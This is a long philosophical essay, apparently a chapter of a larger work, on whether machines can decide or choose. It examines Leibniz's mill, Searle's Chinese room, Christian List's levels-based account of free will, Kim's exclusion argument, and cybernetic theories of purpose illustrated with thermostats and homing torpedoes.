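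Running a pattern for a thousand steps shows what happens within those steps, but not what will happen eventually. A result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 is that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. If there were such a method, someone could use it to write a program that takes the text of any program and works out whether that program would stop if given its own text. The new program would then run for ever if the answer was yes and stop if it was no. Given its own text, it would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so there is no such method. Enthusiasts have built working computers out of gliders and other Life patterns, so there is also no general method that can tell, for every pair of patterns, whether the first will ever lead to the second.

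So a system can be impossible to predict by any shortcut even though its parts determine everything it does. Being unpredictable doesn't mean that it chooses. The R-pentomino surprised the people who first ran it, but it doesn't compare options or select one.

### Leibniz's mill

Leibniz's mill argument, in section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714), can look like another inference from parts to whole. He asks the reader to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs only to simple substances, which have no parts. *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* (Lodge 2014) quotes a draft letter of 1702 in which Leibniz writes that "crude or subtle machines differ only in degree",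 so for him a more refined machine would be no closer to having a mind.

Someone who walked into an enlarged half-adder would also see only gates and no addition. This comparison would answer Leibniz if he had claimed only that no part of the machine perceives. But a visitor could draw the half-adder's wiring diagram and work out from it why the totals are always right, and Leibniz thought that no diagram of shapes and motions, however complete, could explain perception in this way.

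Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds this reasoning in the *New Essays*, Leibniz's reply to John Locke. Leibniz wrote that nobody can conceive how sizes, shapes and motions could combine to produce thought, and inferred that matter does not naturally think. A few lines earlier he had used the same reasoning against Newton's theory of gravity, inferring that matter has no natural power of attraction because nobody could explain mechanically how one body attracts another from a distance. Newton turned out to be much closer to the truth. As Duncan says, this doesn't prove that Leibniz was wrong about the mind, because a physics that allows more than pushes and pulls may explain gravity and still not explain thought. But it shows how hard it is to tell whether something can't be explained or just hasn't been explained yet.

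In a letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, also from 1702, Leibniz argued from a definition instead. He defined perception as the representation of many things in something simple. A mirror can represent a room accurately, and perhaps traces in a brain can too, but mirrors and brains have parts, so by this definition neither perceives. Lodge thinks the same idea probably lies behind the passage in the *Monadology*. In other texts he finds a different argument, that matter cannot perceive because perception is a kind of action and matter is purely passive. These arguments are valid, but the reader has to accept strong premises. Duncan points out that a materialist such as Leibniz's opponent John Toland would have rejected the definition.

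Leibniz's arguments are also about perception and thought, not choosing one option from several. A visitor to an enlarged chess computer could follow the signals from the scored moves to the move it plays, and would understand why it played that one. The mill argument is therefore a problem for machine decisions only if a decision requires perception or consciousness.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined a person inside a computer, doing its work. He was arguing against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a hamburger burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't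 include that detail.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Without his knowledge, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

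According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper he works on and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the reply as the charge that Searle directs our attention to the wrong agent. Dennett defended it in The New York Review of Books in 1982, arguing that denying understanding to the whole because no part has it is a mistake about levels. A person can enjoy a pizza, for example, although no part of the person enjoys it. Dennett also objected to Searle's phrase "bits of paper", because a program that could converse this well would be enormous. He suggested imagining the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff.

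This would fully answer an argument that the room doesn't understand Chinese simply because the man doesn't, but Searle replied that he had never argued that. He accepted that a whole can have properties its parts lack, but said that neither the man nor the whole system has any way to attach meaning to the symbols. To show this, he supposed that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head, outdoors. The man now contains the whole system but still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him.

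Searle's example of the man who memorises the rules proves less than Searle thought. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, so the man's failure to understand doesn't settle whether something in him understands. Suppose he memorises a chess program as rules for changing strings of digits, without being told what the digits stand for. He could beat a strong player by following the rules and not know that he was playing chess. If someone then asked him in English for a good reply to a chess opening, he might have no idea, even though the procedure in his head could find one. His answers are therefore a poor guide to what the procedure can do.

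Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the man's stomach understands too, since we can describe digestion as information processing. The comparison is weak, because anyone who read sensible answers to Chinese questions into a stomach's workings would have to supply the answers themselves, whereas the man's rules produce them. But Searle was right that good answers alone do not prove understanding. The systems reply shows that the system might understand even though the man doesn't, but it gives no reason beyond those answers to think that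 it does.

One suggestion is that symbols get their meaning from connections with the things they stand for. In reply, Searle imagined himself inside a robot with a camera and limbs, running its program. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this. He concluded that the robot has no mental states. Here too his evidence is what the man inside knows, and the man is only one part of the robot.

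None of this supports step 2, and Searle would have rejected it. He thought that neurons together produce understanding much as molecules together produce the liquidity of water. He also thought that a machine could think, because people are machines that think. He denied only that running the right program would be enough, whatever it ran on. He even accepted that a robot controlled by a system of beer cans could in principle behave exactly like a person. So if a decision requires only evaluating options and selecting one, the Chinese room gives no reason to deny that computers make decisions. It does give a reason for doubt, though a disputed one, if a decision also requires understanding the options.

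### The limit of the reply

The redescription fallacy, a mistake related to step 2, is to deny that a system has a capacity merely because we can also describe its workings in simpler terms. The charge of genetic fallacy concerns arguments from a system's origin, which don't rely on step 2 and need a separate answer.

Rejecting step 2 doesn't show that any machine decides, even one that plays chess. Suppose an engineer builds two chess machines from NAND gates. One scores the legal moves and plays the one with the highest score. The other lists the legal moves alphabetically and plays the first. No gate in either machine decides anything, and each machine as a whole does something that no gate does. Yet only the first machine evaluates its options, so only the first meets even the weakest definition of a decision. To find this out, someone has to trace how the gates work together, or test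 whether the machine's moves change when a better one becomes available.

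## Whether a whole can have choices that its parts lack

Even if mindless parts can make up a chooser, we still need to explain what a collection of parts needs in order to be one. Christian List offers a detailed answer. He agrees with incompatibilists that free will requires real alternatives, but argues that people could have them even if the laws of physics are deterministic.

### Three conditions for free will

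On List's account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions. A patient whose leg jerks when a doctor taps the knee has no causal control over the movement, because no intention caused it. The conditions apply to the whole agent, so free will belongs to the person rather than the brain. Similarly, if an AI system had free will, the computer running it would not.

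List explains in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that each condition for free will has its own sceptics. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland argued that neuroscience would eventually replace explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, which would leave no intentional agents. Others argue that determinism removes all alternatives, or that brain states, rather than our intentions, cause our actions. If any of these arguments succeeds, nobody has free will in List's sense.

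List's general reply is that the sceptics are looking at the wrong level of description. Quantum mechanics has no term for unemployment, but nobody concludes that unemployment is unreal. Suppose a passenger asks one taxi driver to go to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to go to King's Cross, and each driver goes where asked. A physicist who traced every particle in the two brains and the two cars would struggle to say what the journeys had in common. It is easy to say if we describe the drivers as agents who understood the request and had a reason to carry it out.

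List turns this into an argument with two premises.

1. Our best explanations of human behaviour treat people as agents who choose between alternatives and control what they do. These explanations cannot do without that assumption, and it is compatible with the rest of science.
2. If our best explanations cannot do without some property, and the property is compatible with the rest of science, we have good reason, at least for now, to think it is real.
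3. So we have good reason, at least for now, to think that people have agency, alternatives and control.

The words "at least for now" matter because List says he would give up the conclusion if scientists found better explanations that did not refer to choice.

Dennett would not need the second premise, since for him being an agent just is being usefully predictable as one. List compares explanatory success to a driving licence, which is good evidence that its holder can drive but isn't what the ability consists in. The difference matters when the evidence misleads, as when a child at a puppet show predicts the puppet's movements quite well by supposing that it is afraid of the crocodile, though it is the puppeteer who plans them. List can say that the child's success is weak evidence and that a better explanation overrides it. He also sets a higher standard than usefulness, counting a system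 as a chooser only if treating it as one explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative. This is why he excludes thermostats and chess computers.

### Alternatives in a deterministic system

Many compatibilists think free will doesn't require alternatives. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett used the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly told Church authorities, "Here I stand; I can do no other". Luther's stand looks free, although he said he had no alternative. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his values, which he was unwilling to do.

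Other compatibilists, such as G. E. Moore, kept the idea that people could have done otherwise, but took it to mean that they would have done otherwise had they chosen to. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2014) objects that this definition is too weak. Suppose a man's obsession makes him unable even to try to leave his house. It may still be true that he would get out if he tried, but we wouldn't say he is able to leave.

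List therefore argues for a stronger claim, that more than one action is possible for the agent in its actual state. He uses a simple model to show that determinism doesn't rule this out, though it seems to. A smaller version of his model follows.

Suppose the complete physical state of a system is either *a1* or *a2*. The laws of physics always turn *a1* into *b* and *a2* into *c*, so nothing happens by chance. Psychologists describe the same system in less detail. They count *a1* and *a2* as one state, A, just as they might treat two slightly different patterns of brain activity as the same wish for a hot drink. They call *b* "making tea" (B) and *c* "making coffee" (C).

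| Level of description | State now | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | *a1* | *b* |
| Physical | *a2* | *c* |
| Psychological | A | B or C |

A history is a sequence of states over time. List calls a system deterministic at a given level if any two possible histories that are the same up to some moment remain the same afterwards. The physical histories *a1*–*b* and *a2*–*c* differ from the start, so the system is deterministic at the physical level. The psychological histories A–B and A–C start the same and then diverge, so the system is indeterministic at the psychological level.

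Going further back makes no difference. Suppose *a1* came from an earlier state *z1* and *a2* came from *z2*, and psychologists count *z1* and *z2* as the same state, Z. The two histories then share the psychological past Z–A, although they differed physically at both moments. The same could be true of every earlier moment.

The model requires no soul and no break in the laws of physics. Its psychological states supervene on its physical states, which means that two systems cannot differ psychologically without differing physically. This holds in the example because any system in physical state *a1* is also in psychological state A. The branching arises because several physical states can realise the same psychological state.

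A system can also be indeterministic at the physical level and deterministic at the psychological one. This happens if a physical state can turn into *b1* or *b2* by pure chance, but psychologists count both as making tea. So on List's account, chance events in the brain are neither necessary nor sufficient for having alternatives.

The usual argument against compatibilism moves from "only one future is physically possible" to "only one action is possible for the agent". The tea drinker is a counterexample to this step if "possible for the agent" means possible given the agent's psychological state. List supports this reading by citing the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued in 1977 that "can" always means "can in view of" something. A traveller can fly to Paris in view of the timetable but perhaps not in view of the fare. In Kratzer's example, a judge wonders whether a murderer could have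 acted otherwise, and a philosopher answers that, given the whole situation, he couldn't. The philosopher has misunderstood the judge, who was asking what was possible given only certain aspects of the situation. List thinks the relevant aspects are the ones in our best theories of human agency.

Kratzer's point explains how "he could have acted otherwise" can be true in one sense and false in another. It doesn't establish which sense matters for free will, and an incompatibilist can insist that the philosopher's question was the better one. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks philosophers still underrate this kind of defence of compatibilism, but finds List's version questionable.

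### Whether the openness is only ignorance

An obvious objection to the model is that if the system is in *a1*, it is going to make tea. A psychologist who says it may make tea or coffee just doesn't know which physical state it is in.

Gebharter's *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?* (2020) develops this objection with probabilities. In one version of his model, an agent starts in one of three physical states, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The last two realise the same psychological state but eventually lead to different actions. Given only the psychological state, one action has a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 and the other 0.625, so both seem possible. But in a deterministic world the agent is in one of the three physical states. If we give that state a probability of 1 and the others 0, one action becomes certain and the other impossible. Gebharter concludes that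 probabilities between 0 and 1 could explain why an agent feels free, but not how the agent could be free.

List has three replies. The first is that the objection changes the subject. Indeterminism at the psychological level means that the psychological state doesn't settle what happens next, and this remains true however much the physical state settles. The second is that we should treat all the sciences alike. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, List says that if the best science of coin tosses treats them as random, their randomness is as real as anything in particle physics. The third is that if we accepted only what appears at the most detailed level, we would also have to deny that surfaces are solid and that wars happen.

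His last reply is that there may be no most detailed level. He and Marcus Pivato described an imaginary world with infinitely many levels, each more detailed than the one before, which alternate between deterministic and indeterministic. Asking whether such a world is deterministic would make no sense without naming a level. But this reply doesn't help if our world has a most detailed level and that level is deterministic, which is the case that worries incompatibilists.

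The other replies establish that the branching is a real feature of the psychological description, but not that it is the kind of openness people want. *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (Sekatskaya and Gebharter, 2024) explains the problem using the fixity of the past, the principle that nobody can do anything that would require the past or the laws of nature to have been different. Suppose the system was in *a1* and made tea. It could have made coffee only if it had been in *a2*, which would have required a different physical past. So List's alternatives keep the psychological past the same but require a different physical past.

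Compatibilists like Moore also consider slightly different pasts when they ask what someone could have done. Sekatskaya and Gebharter conclude that List's view is consistent only as a version of this older compatibilism. They still think a modified version may be as close as anyone can get to real alternatives in a deterministic world. Elzein and Pernu (2017), in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*, also argue that views like List's don't break the deadlock between compatibilists and incompatibilists, even though these views appear to give incompatibilists the alternatives they ask for.

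List's alternatives also depend on how finely psychologists describe people. Suppose they discover that everyone in *a1* has a faint memory of a bad cup of coffee and nobody in *a2* does. They would then treat A as two psychological states, one leading to tea and the other to coffee, and the branching would disappear. List accepts that a fully deterministic psychology would refute free will as he defines it, but he doesn't expect one, because genes, upbringing and similar factors explain only part of the variation in people's behaviour. That is weak evidence for openness, since we would see the same unexplained variation if psychologists had missed some of the causes.

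It is also unclear whether the human sciences need this openness. Economists describe a shopper as choosing from several options. The philosopher Gideon Rosen asked whether these might be only options the shopper believes she has. List replies that economists distinguish the options people have from the ones they notice, so they can't mean only the believed ones. This answers Rosen well, but an economist may call soup an available option because the shopper would get it if she picked it up and paid. That is Moore's conditional sense, which fits determinism without appeal to levels of description. List's argument works only if economists need a stronger sense of "option" than this.

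Openness raises a further difficulty, which the philosopher Alfred Mele calls the problem of present luck. If a woman's psychological state allows both tea and coffee, then nothing in her mind determines which she makes. In the model, the difference between *a1* and *a2* determines it, and she has no control over that.

List replies that having several options is not the same as choosing at random. In *Two Intuitions about Free Will* (2014), he and Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguish having alternatives from intentionally endorsing one of them. Luther could have recanted, but he could not have recanted and endorsed doing so. His stand was not a fluke, because it was the only option that fitted his convictions.

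This explains why Luther's choice made sense, but not why he chose as he did rather than recanting, since by List's own account he could have recanted with exactly the same convictions. List himself thinks that good explanations of behaviour usually show why someone did one thing rather than another. A compatibilist who holds that Luther's convictions determine what he does can give such an explanation, but must give up the branching that List wants to keep.

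### Kim's exclusion argument

Even if the alternatives are real, an agent must also control which one happens. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument that casts doubt on such control. Suppose Ann raises her arm to vote.

1. Ann's brain state is enough to cause her arm to rise.
2. Her intention to vote depends on her brain state but is not identical with it.
3. If one state is enough to cause an event, no other state at that time also causes it, unless the event has two independent causes.
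4. Ann's arm movement doesn't have two independent causes.
5. So her intention doesn't cause her arm to rise.

Premise 1 comes from the idea that physical events have sufficient physical causes whenever they have causes at all. List accepts premise 2, as do others who think that minds depend on brains but that psychology does not reduce to physics. The exception in premise 3 covers cases such as two assassins shooting a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Premise 4 is that Ann's actions are not like this. Her intention and her brain state are not two separate causes that happen to coincide every time she acts.

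Kim's conclusion resembles Huxley's claim that consciousness has no effect on the body. Huxley relied on observations of frogs and an injured soldier, but Kim's argument would apply to any system with higher-level states. For example, the voltages in a chess computer are enough to produce its next move, so by Kim's argument the program's high score for that move would play no part in causing it.

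Kim, who did not think that minds are powerless, used the argument against premise 2. If Ann's intention is a state of her brain, the conclusion no longer follows. *My brain made me do it*, a 2017 paper by List and the philosopher Peter Menzies, sets out a version directed against free will. If an action is free only when the agent's mental states cause it, and the brain is always the real cause, then no action is free.

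Some critics objected that Kim's argument would also imply that brains cause nothing, since brain states depend on the states of particles. Kim answered that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack. A ten-kilogram table, for example, can do things that none of its molecules can. His argument was about two properties of the same whole, one of which depends on the other, such as Ann's intention and the total state of her brain, so rejecting the fallacy of composition doesn't answer it.

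### Causes that make a difference

A well-known reply uses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's 1992 example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, so by the reasoning of premise 3, its being red played no part in causing the peck. But it seems wrong to say that she pecked because the triangle was scarlet. She pecked because it was red, and she would have pecked at a crimson one too.

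List and Menzies developed this kind of reply in a 2009 paper. They say that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect, and List applies two tests to decide whether a mental state causes an action:

1. If the person did not have the mental state, they would not perform the action.
2. If the person had the mental state in other similar circumstances, they would still perform the action.

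The pigeon's case has the same structure. Red passes both tests, because the pigeon would not have pecked if the triangle had not been red, and she would still have pecked if it had been red in slightly different circumstances. Scarlet fails the first test, because a triangle that wasn't scarlet might still have been red, and she would then have pecked anyway.

Ann's intention is like red, and the exact pattern of firing in her brain is like scarlet. If she had not intended to vote, her arm would have stayed down. If that exact pattern had not occurred, a slightly different one would probably have realised the same intention, and her arm would have gone up anyway. So the intention made the difference rather than the exact pattern, although the pattern was enough to produce the movement. If causes have to make a difference, premise 3 fails, because a state can be enough for an effect without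 ruling out something else as the cause.

Whether an intention passes the tests depends on how the brain works. Suppose Ann's nerves were so delicate that her arm rose only when one exact neural pattern realised her intention. Her intention would then fail the second test, and she would have little control over her arm.

List uses the same idea to respond to a famous experiment. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note, using a fast-moving clock, when they first felt the urge. Their brain activity started to build up about a third of a second before that moment. List points out that people can still call off the movement after the build-up has started, so it doesn't guarantee that they will move. He thinks the build-up is part of how the brain carries out a voluntary action.

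Defenders of Kim have two main answers to the difference-making account. One is that something can make a difference to an effect without producing it. If a gardener forgets to water a plant, its death depends on his failure, but the failure did not act on the plant; dehydration in its cells killed it. Kim thought that agency requires causes that produce their effects, and Ann's neurons may produce the movement while her intention only makes a difference to it.

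The two sides are partly talking about different relations. Difference-making seems closer to what we ordinarily mean by control. Someone who wants to change Ann's vote will do better to give her a reason than to interfere with her neurons, since whether she raises her arm depends on what she intends. But Kim's defenders can accept all this and still say that physical processes produce the movement of her arm.

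The other answer is that the pigeon comparison is unfair to the physical side. Scarlet is too specific, but red is also a physical feature of the triangle. All the brain patterns behind Ann's intention may likewise share a broader physical property. This property would pass both tests, and Kim could then say that it is the real cause or that it is identical with the intention.

List doubts that physicists could describe such a property. Every expression in a language is a finite string of symbols, so we could number all the expressions. If a brain has infinitely many possible physical states, however, there are too many sets of such states to number. Almost all of these sets therefore have no description in the language of physics. Ann's intention corresponds to the set of all physical states that would realise it, and List thinks it would be a fluke if that set had a description.

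The mathematics is right, but the conclusion is less secure, because Ann's intention is not a randomly chosen set. The expressions of psychological language can also be put in a numbered list, so the states it can describe are just as rare among all possible sets. Whatever makes them describable in one language may make them describable in the other. The argument also assumes infinitely many states, but a digital computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2<sup>*n*</sup> memory states, so at that level a long enough list could describe any set of them. For computers, List must rely on the weaker point that nobody could use such a list to explain anything.

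Control and alternatives are also in some tension. The second test requires Ann's intention to lead reliably to her action, but her alternatives require that her psychological state leave the action open. List avoids a contradiction by applying the test only to the most similar circumstances, so her intention could still fail to produce the vote in more remote ones. Someone else might say that the action is open only while Ann is making up her mind, and that her intention, once formed, settles what she does. That would give her firm control over her arm, but Mele could then ask what settled which intention she formed.

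### Predictability, consciousness and responsibility

An agent can be predictable and still meet all three conditions. List dislikes alcoholic drinks and never orders one in a restaurant, so his friends can predict what he will order, but he still chooses it. Predictable behaviour is often a sign that someone has stable reasons, and behaving erratically would not make them freer. But on his account, if psychological laws made it impossible for him to order wine, and not just very unlikely, he would have no alternative to a soft drink.

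List separates free will from consciousness because outside observers can look for agency, alternatives and control, whereas consciousness concerns what it is like to be the subject. He thinks a being could in principle have either without the other. He adds that free agents may often be conscious in practice, and that his definition leaves this open.

On his account, moral responsibility requires more than free will. He thinks chimpanzees probably meet all three conditions for free will, but nobody should put one on trial for theft, because it lacks the capacity for moral thought. A responsible agent also needs relevant information about what it is doing. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong medicine because someone switched the labels acts freely but may not be to blame.

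Because List separates free will from consciousness, he can extend it to organisations. He and the philosopher Philip Pettit have argued that firms, courts and states can be agents in their own right. Organisations are an unusual case in this debate because their members also make decisions, but an organisation can still make a decision that its members would not. Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether to buy a van, and everyone agrees to buy it only if it is safe and affordable.

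| Member | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes directly on the purchase, it rejects the van by two votes to one. If it votes on safety and affordability and then applies the agreed rule, it buys the van, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so the committee's decision depends on its procedure as well as on those opinions. List compares such a procedure to a computer's operating system, which links the machine's low-level states to its high-level ones.

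The example shows how an organisation can reach conclusions of its own, but not that every committee is an agent. A group that meets once to buy a van has few goals and may never act again. List has in mind organisations whose goals and beliefs guide what they do over time. He thinks economists have good reason to treat many firms this way, and that being able to hold firms responsible would be useful because they can do more damage than most individuals.

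Systems can meet List's conditions to different degrees, since they differ in how rich their beliefs and goals are, how many options they have, and how much control they have over what they do. He therefore says that judgments of free will may come in degrees. Initiative also varies. A self-driving car waits until someone gives it a destination, whereas a military drone that guarded a coastline for months and dealt with threats nobody had listed in advance would take much more initiative. List compares a machine on standby to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant until it wakes. But he gives no rule for weighing one condition against another, so his account leaves open whether a firm with enormous resources and a single goal has more free will than a chimpanzee with many goals and little power.

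## Whether a thermostat or a homing torpedo makes decisions

A thermostat is so much simpler than a firm or a chimpanzee that we can follow everything it does and ask at each step whether it has decided anything. Suppose someone wants a room at 20°C. If the heating switched at exactly that temperature, it would go on and off every few moments, so the maker has set the thermostat to turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. Suppose the room loses 1°C an hour with the heating off and gains 2°C an hour with it on. Inside the thermostat, a metal strip bends as it warms and straightens as it cools, opening and closing an electrical contact.

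| Time | Room temperature | What the thermostat does | Heating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 21°C | The strip opens the contact | Off |
| 1 pm | 20°C | Nothing changes | Off |
| 2 pm | 19°C | The strip closes the contact | On |
| 2.30 pm | 20°C | Nothing changes | On |
| 3 pm | 21°C | The strip opens the contact | Off |

The room is at 20°C at both 1 pm and 2.30 pm, but the heating is off at 1 pm and on at 2.30 pm. This is because the thermostat's contact stays in its last position until the strip moves far enough to change it. Someone who saw only those two moments might wrongly think the thermostat had chosen differently.

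The thermostat comes closest to making a decision at 2 pm, when it turns the heating on, but it has no process that evaluates the options, which even the weakest definition of a decision requires. It checks the temperature against a fixed mark without comparing how the room would be with the heating on or off. The device doesn't contain the target of 20°C either. Only the marks at 19°C and 21°C affect what it does, and if anyone made a decision, it was the person who chose them.

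An engineer could build a thermostat that evaluates its options. It forecasts the temperature an hour ahead for each setting and picks the setting whose forecast is closer to 20°C. When the room is at 19.2°C, it forecasts 18.2°C with the heating off and 21.2°C with it on, so it turns the heating on. At 19.8°C the forecasts are 18.8°C and 21.8°C, so it turns the heating off. The two forecasts are equally far from 20°C when the room is at 19.5°C, so in this room the forecasting thermostat behaves exactly like an ordinary one with a single switching point at 19.5°C.

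If the owner switched to a heater that warmed the room by 4°C an hour and someone entered that rate, the forecasting thermostat would switch at 18.5°C, while the ordinary one would still switch at its old temperature. One formal test of agency is whether a device would adapt if its actions had different effects, and an ordinary thermostat fails it once it is installed.

### Purpose as feedback

A thermostat may not evaluate options, but it keeps a room near 20°C in both mild and cold weather, as if it were trying to. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that some machines really do have purposes. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would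 be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and a goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at how an object and its surroundings affect each other, not at what the object is made of. They counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and divided behaviour into classes. The table presents their divisions as questions, each of which applies only if the answer to the one above it is yes.

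| Question | Example of yes | Example of no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy itself? | A running cat | A thrown stone |
| Is the behaviour directed at a goal? | Lifting a glass of water to drink | The spin of a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way? | A target-seeking torpedo | A snake's strike at a frog |
| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | A cat heading off a running mouse | An amoeba following whatever it reacts to |

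"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. On this definition, not every machine has a purpose of its own. People design roulette wheels so that they will not aim at any result. A clock runs in an orderly way but works towards no final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun itself works.

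A simple target-seeking torpedo has an underwater microphone on each side. If the ship's engines are louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the sound is equal on both sides. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the remaining error controls the correction. The torpedo keeps heading for the ship even if the ship turns or the current pushes the torpedo aside.

Feedback can also fail when the corrections are too large. Suppose a torpedo points 10° too far left, and each correction is one and a half times the error. It turns 15° to the right, which leaves it 5° too far right. The next correction leaves it 2.5° too far left, and it soon settles on its course. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo ends up 15° too far right, then 22.5° too far left, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar failure in patients with disease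 of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

The similarity is good evidence that people and torpedoes steer in much the same way, but it doesn't show that torpedoes decide where to go. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves observed that when we drink from a glass, we select only the purpose, and the muscle movements follow automatically. The torpedo does the automatic part, but nothing in it corresponds to selecting the purpose, which is what we would ordinarily call a decision.

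Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow found no quality that all living things have and all machines lack, and they thought the difference between people and other mammals might be partly a matter of how complex a prediction each can make. A cat chasing a mouse has to predict one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's, and shooting with a bow requires still more. In Adler's terms, this would make any difference in kind superficial. The three saw no conflict between purpose and determinism. The torpedo's present error is enough to turn its rudder, so the future collision need not act as a cause.

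### The car and the empty mousehole

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought these definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, he pointed out that if any change relative to the surroundings is behaviour, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also noted that Rosenblueth and colleagues never defined "correlation", and he took it to mean only that two things stand in some relation to each other. On that reading, a clock has a goal after all, because when its spring runs down, its hands stop at a definite place on the dial, which is a final condition in a definite relation to something else. Taylor doubted that anyone could say which result is the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly referring to people's purposes.

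Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year with an example quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*. A car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. They also answered the suspicion that a machine's goal is really its maker's. As Tugby (2024) reports in *The property of goal-directedness*, they pointed out that a weapon could turn out to be organised so as to kill innocent people, although its designer did not intend this.

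The car is a persuasive example when we ask how it stays behind the man, but less so when we ask why it is following him. A human driver who had mistaken him for someone else would brake on seeing his face. An automatic car that responds only to the outline of a person would not, because its behaviour doesn't depend on any belief about who he is.

Taylor conceded in his rejoinder that the reply had cleared up some of the difficulties and that he ought to give his own account. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires something and behaves as it does because it believes this will help bring it about. He credited the idea to Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. On this account, an observer has to infer other people's purposes from what they do, but an agent can know its own without watching itself.

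Taylor allowed that a belief can be tacit. If a man's chair collapses under him, we can say he believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. This makes Taylor's account more realistic but weakens it as an objection to the claim that machines make decisions. If a belief doesn't require any thought, someone could say the torpedo tacitly believes turning left will bring it closer to the ship, and Taylor would need another reason to deny it.

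The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem, that of missing goals. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but there is no mouse. The cat seems to be trying to catch one, yet it cannot be receiving signals from a mouse that isn't there, and it will never reach the final condition. We also can't tell what the cat is after from its crouching, since it might crouch the same way to catch a bird.

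Later theories tried to define goals by patterns of behaviour. In the version Tugby describes, a system is directed at an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points and corrects for disturbances along the way. A falcon that chases its prey round obstacles meets both conditions. The cat at the empty hole has no chance to meet them, so defenders of these theories argued that it would chase a mouse if one appeared.

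Tugby shows why this is harder to state than it looks. Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the owner would offer the cat some salmon, and the cat would forget the mouse. The cat is still waiting for a mouse now, although it would never catch one. It would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't waiting for cream. One could add that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles, but nobody can list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is just anything that stops the cat, the claim becomes that it would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any goal.

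These difficulties show that it is hard to define a goal by behaviour alone, not that cats lack goals. For simple machines, it may be unclear what the goal is. During the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw off German acoustic torpedoes. If a torpedo follows the noisemaker, has it missed its goal or reached it? The navy that launched it wanted to sink a ship, but how the torpedo would behave in various circumstances better fits the goal of reaching the loudest noise. The same problem arises with a thermostat. If someone holds a candle under it, the heating stays off while the room freezes, so the thermostat regulates the temperature of its own metal strip, and regulates the room's temperature only as long as the two match.

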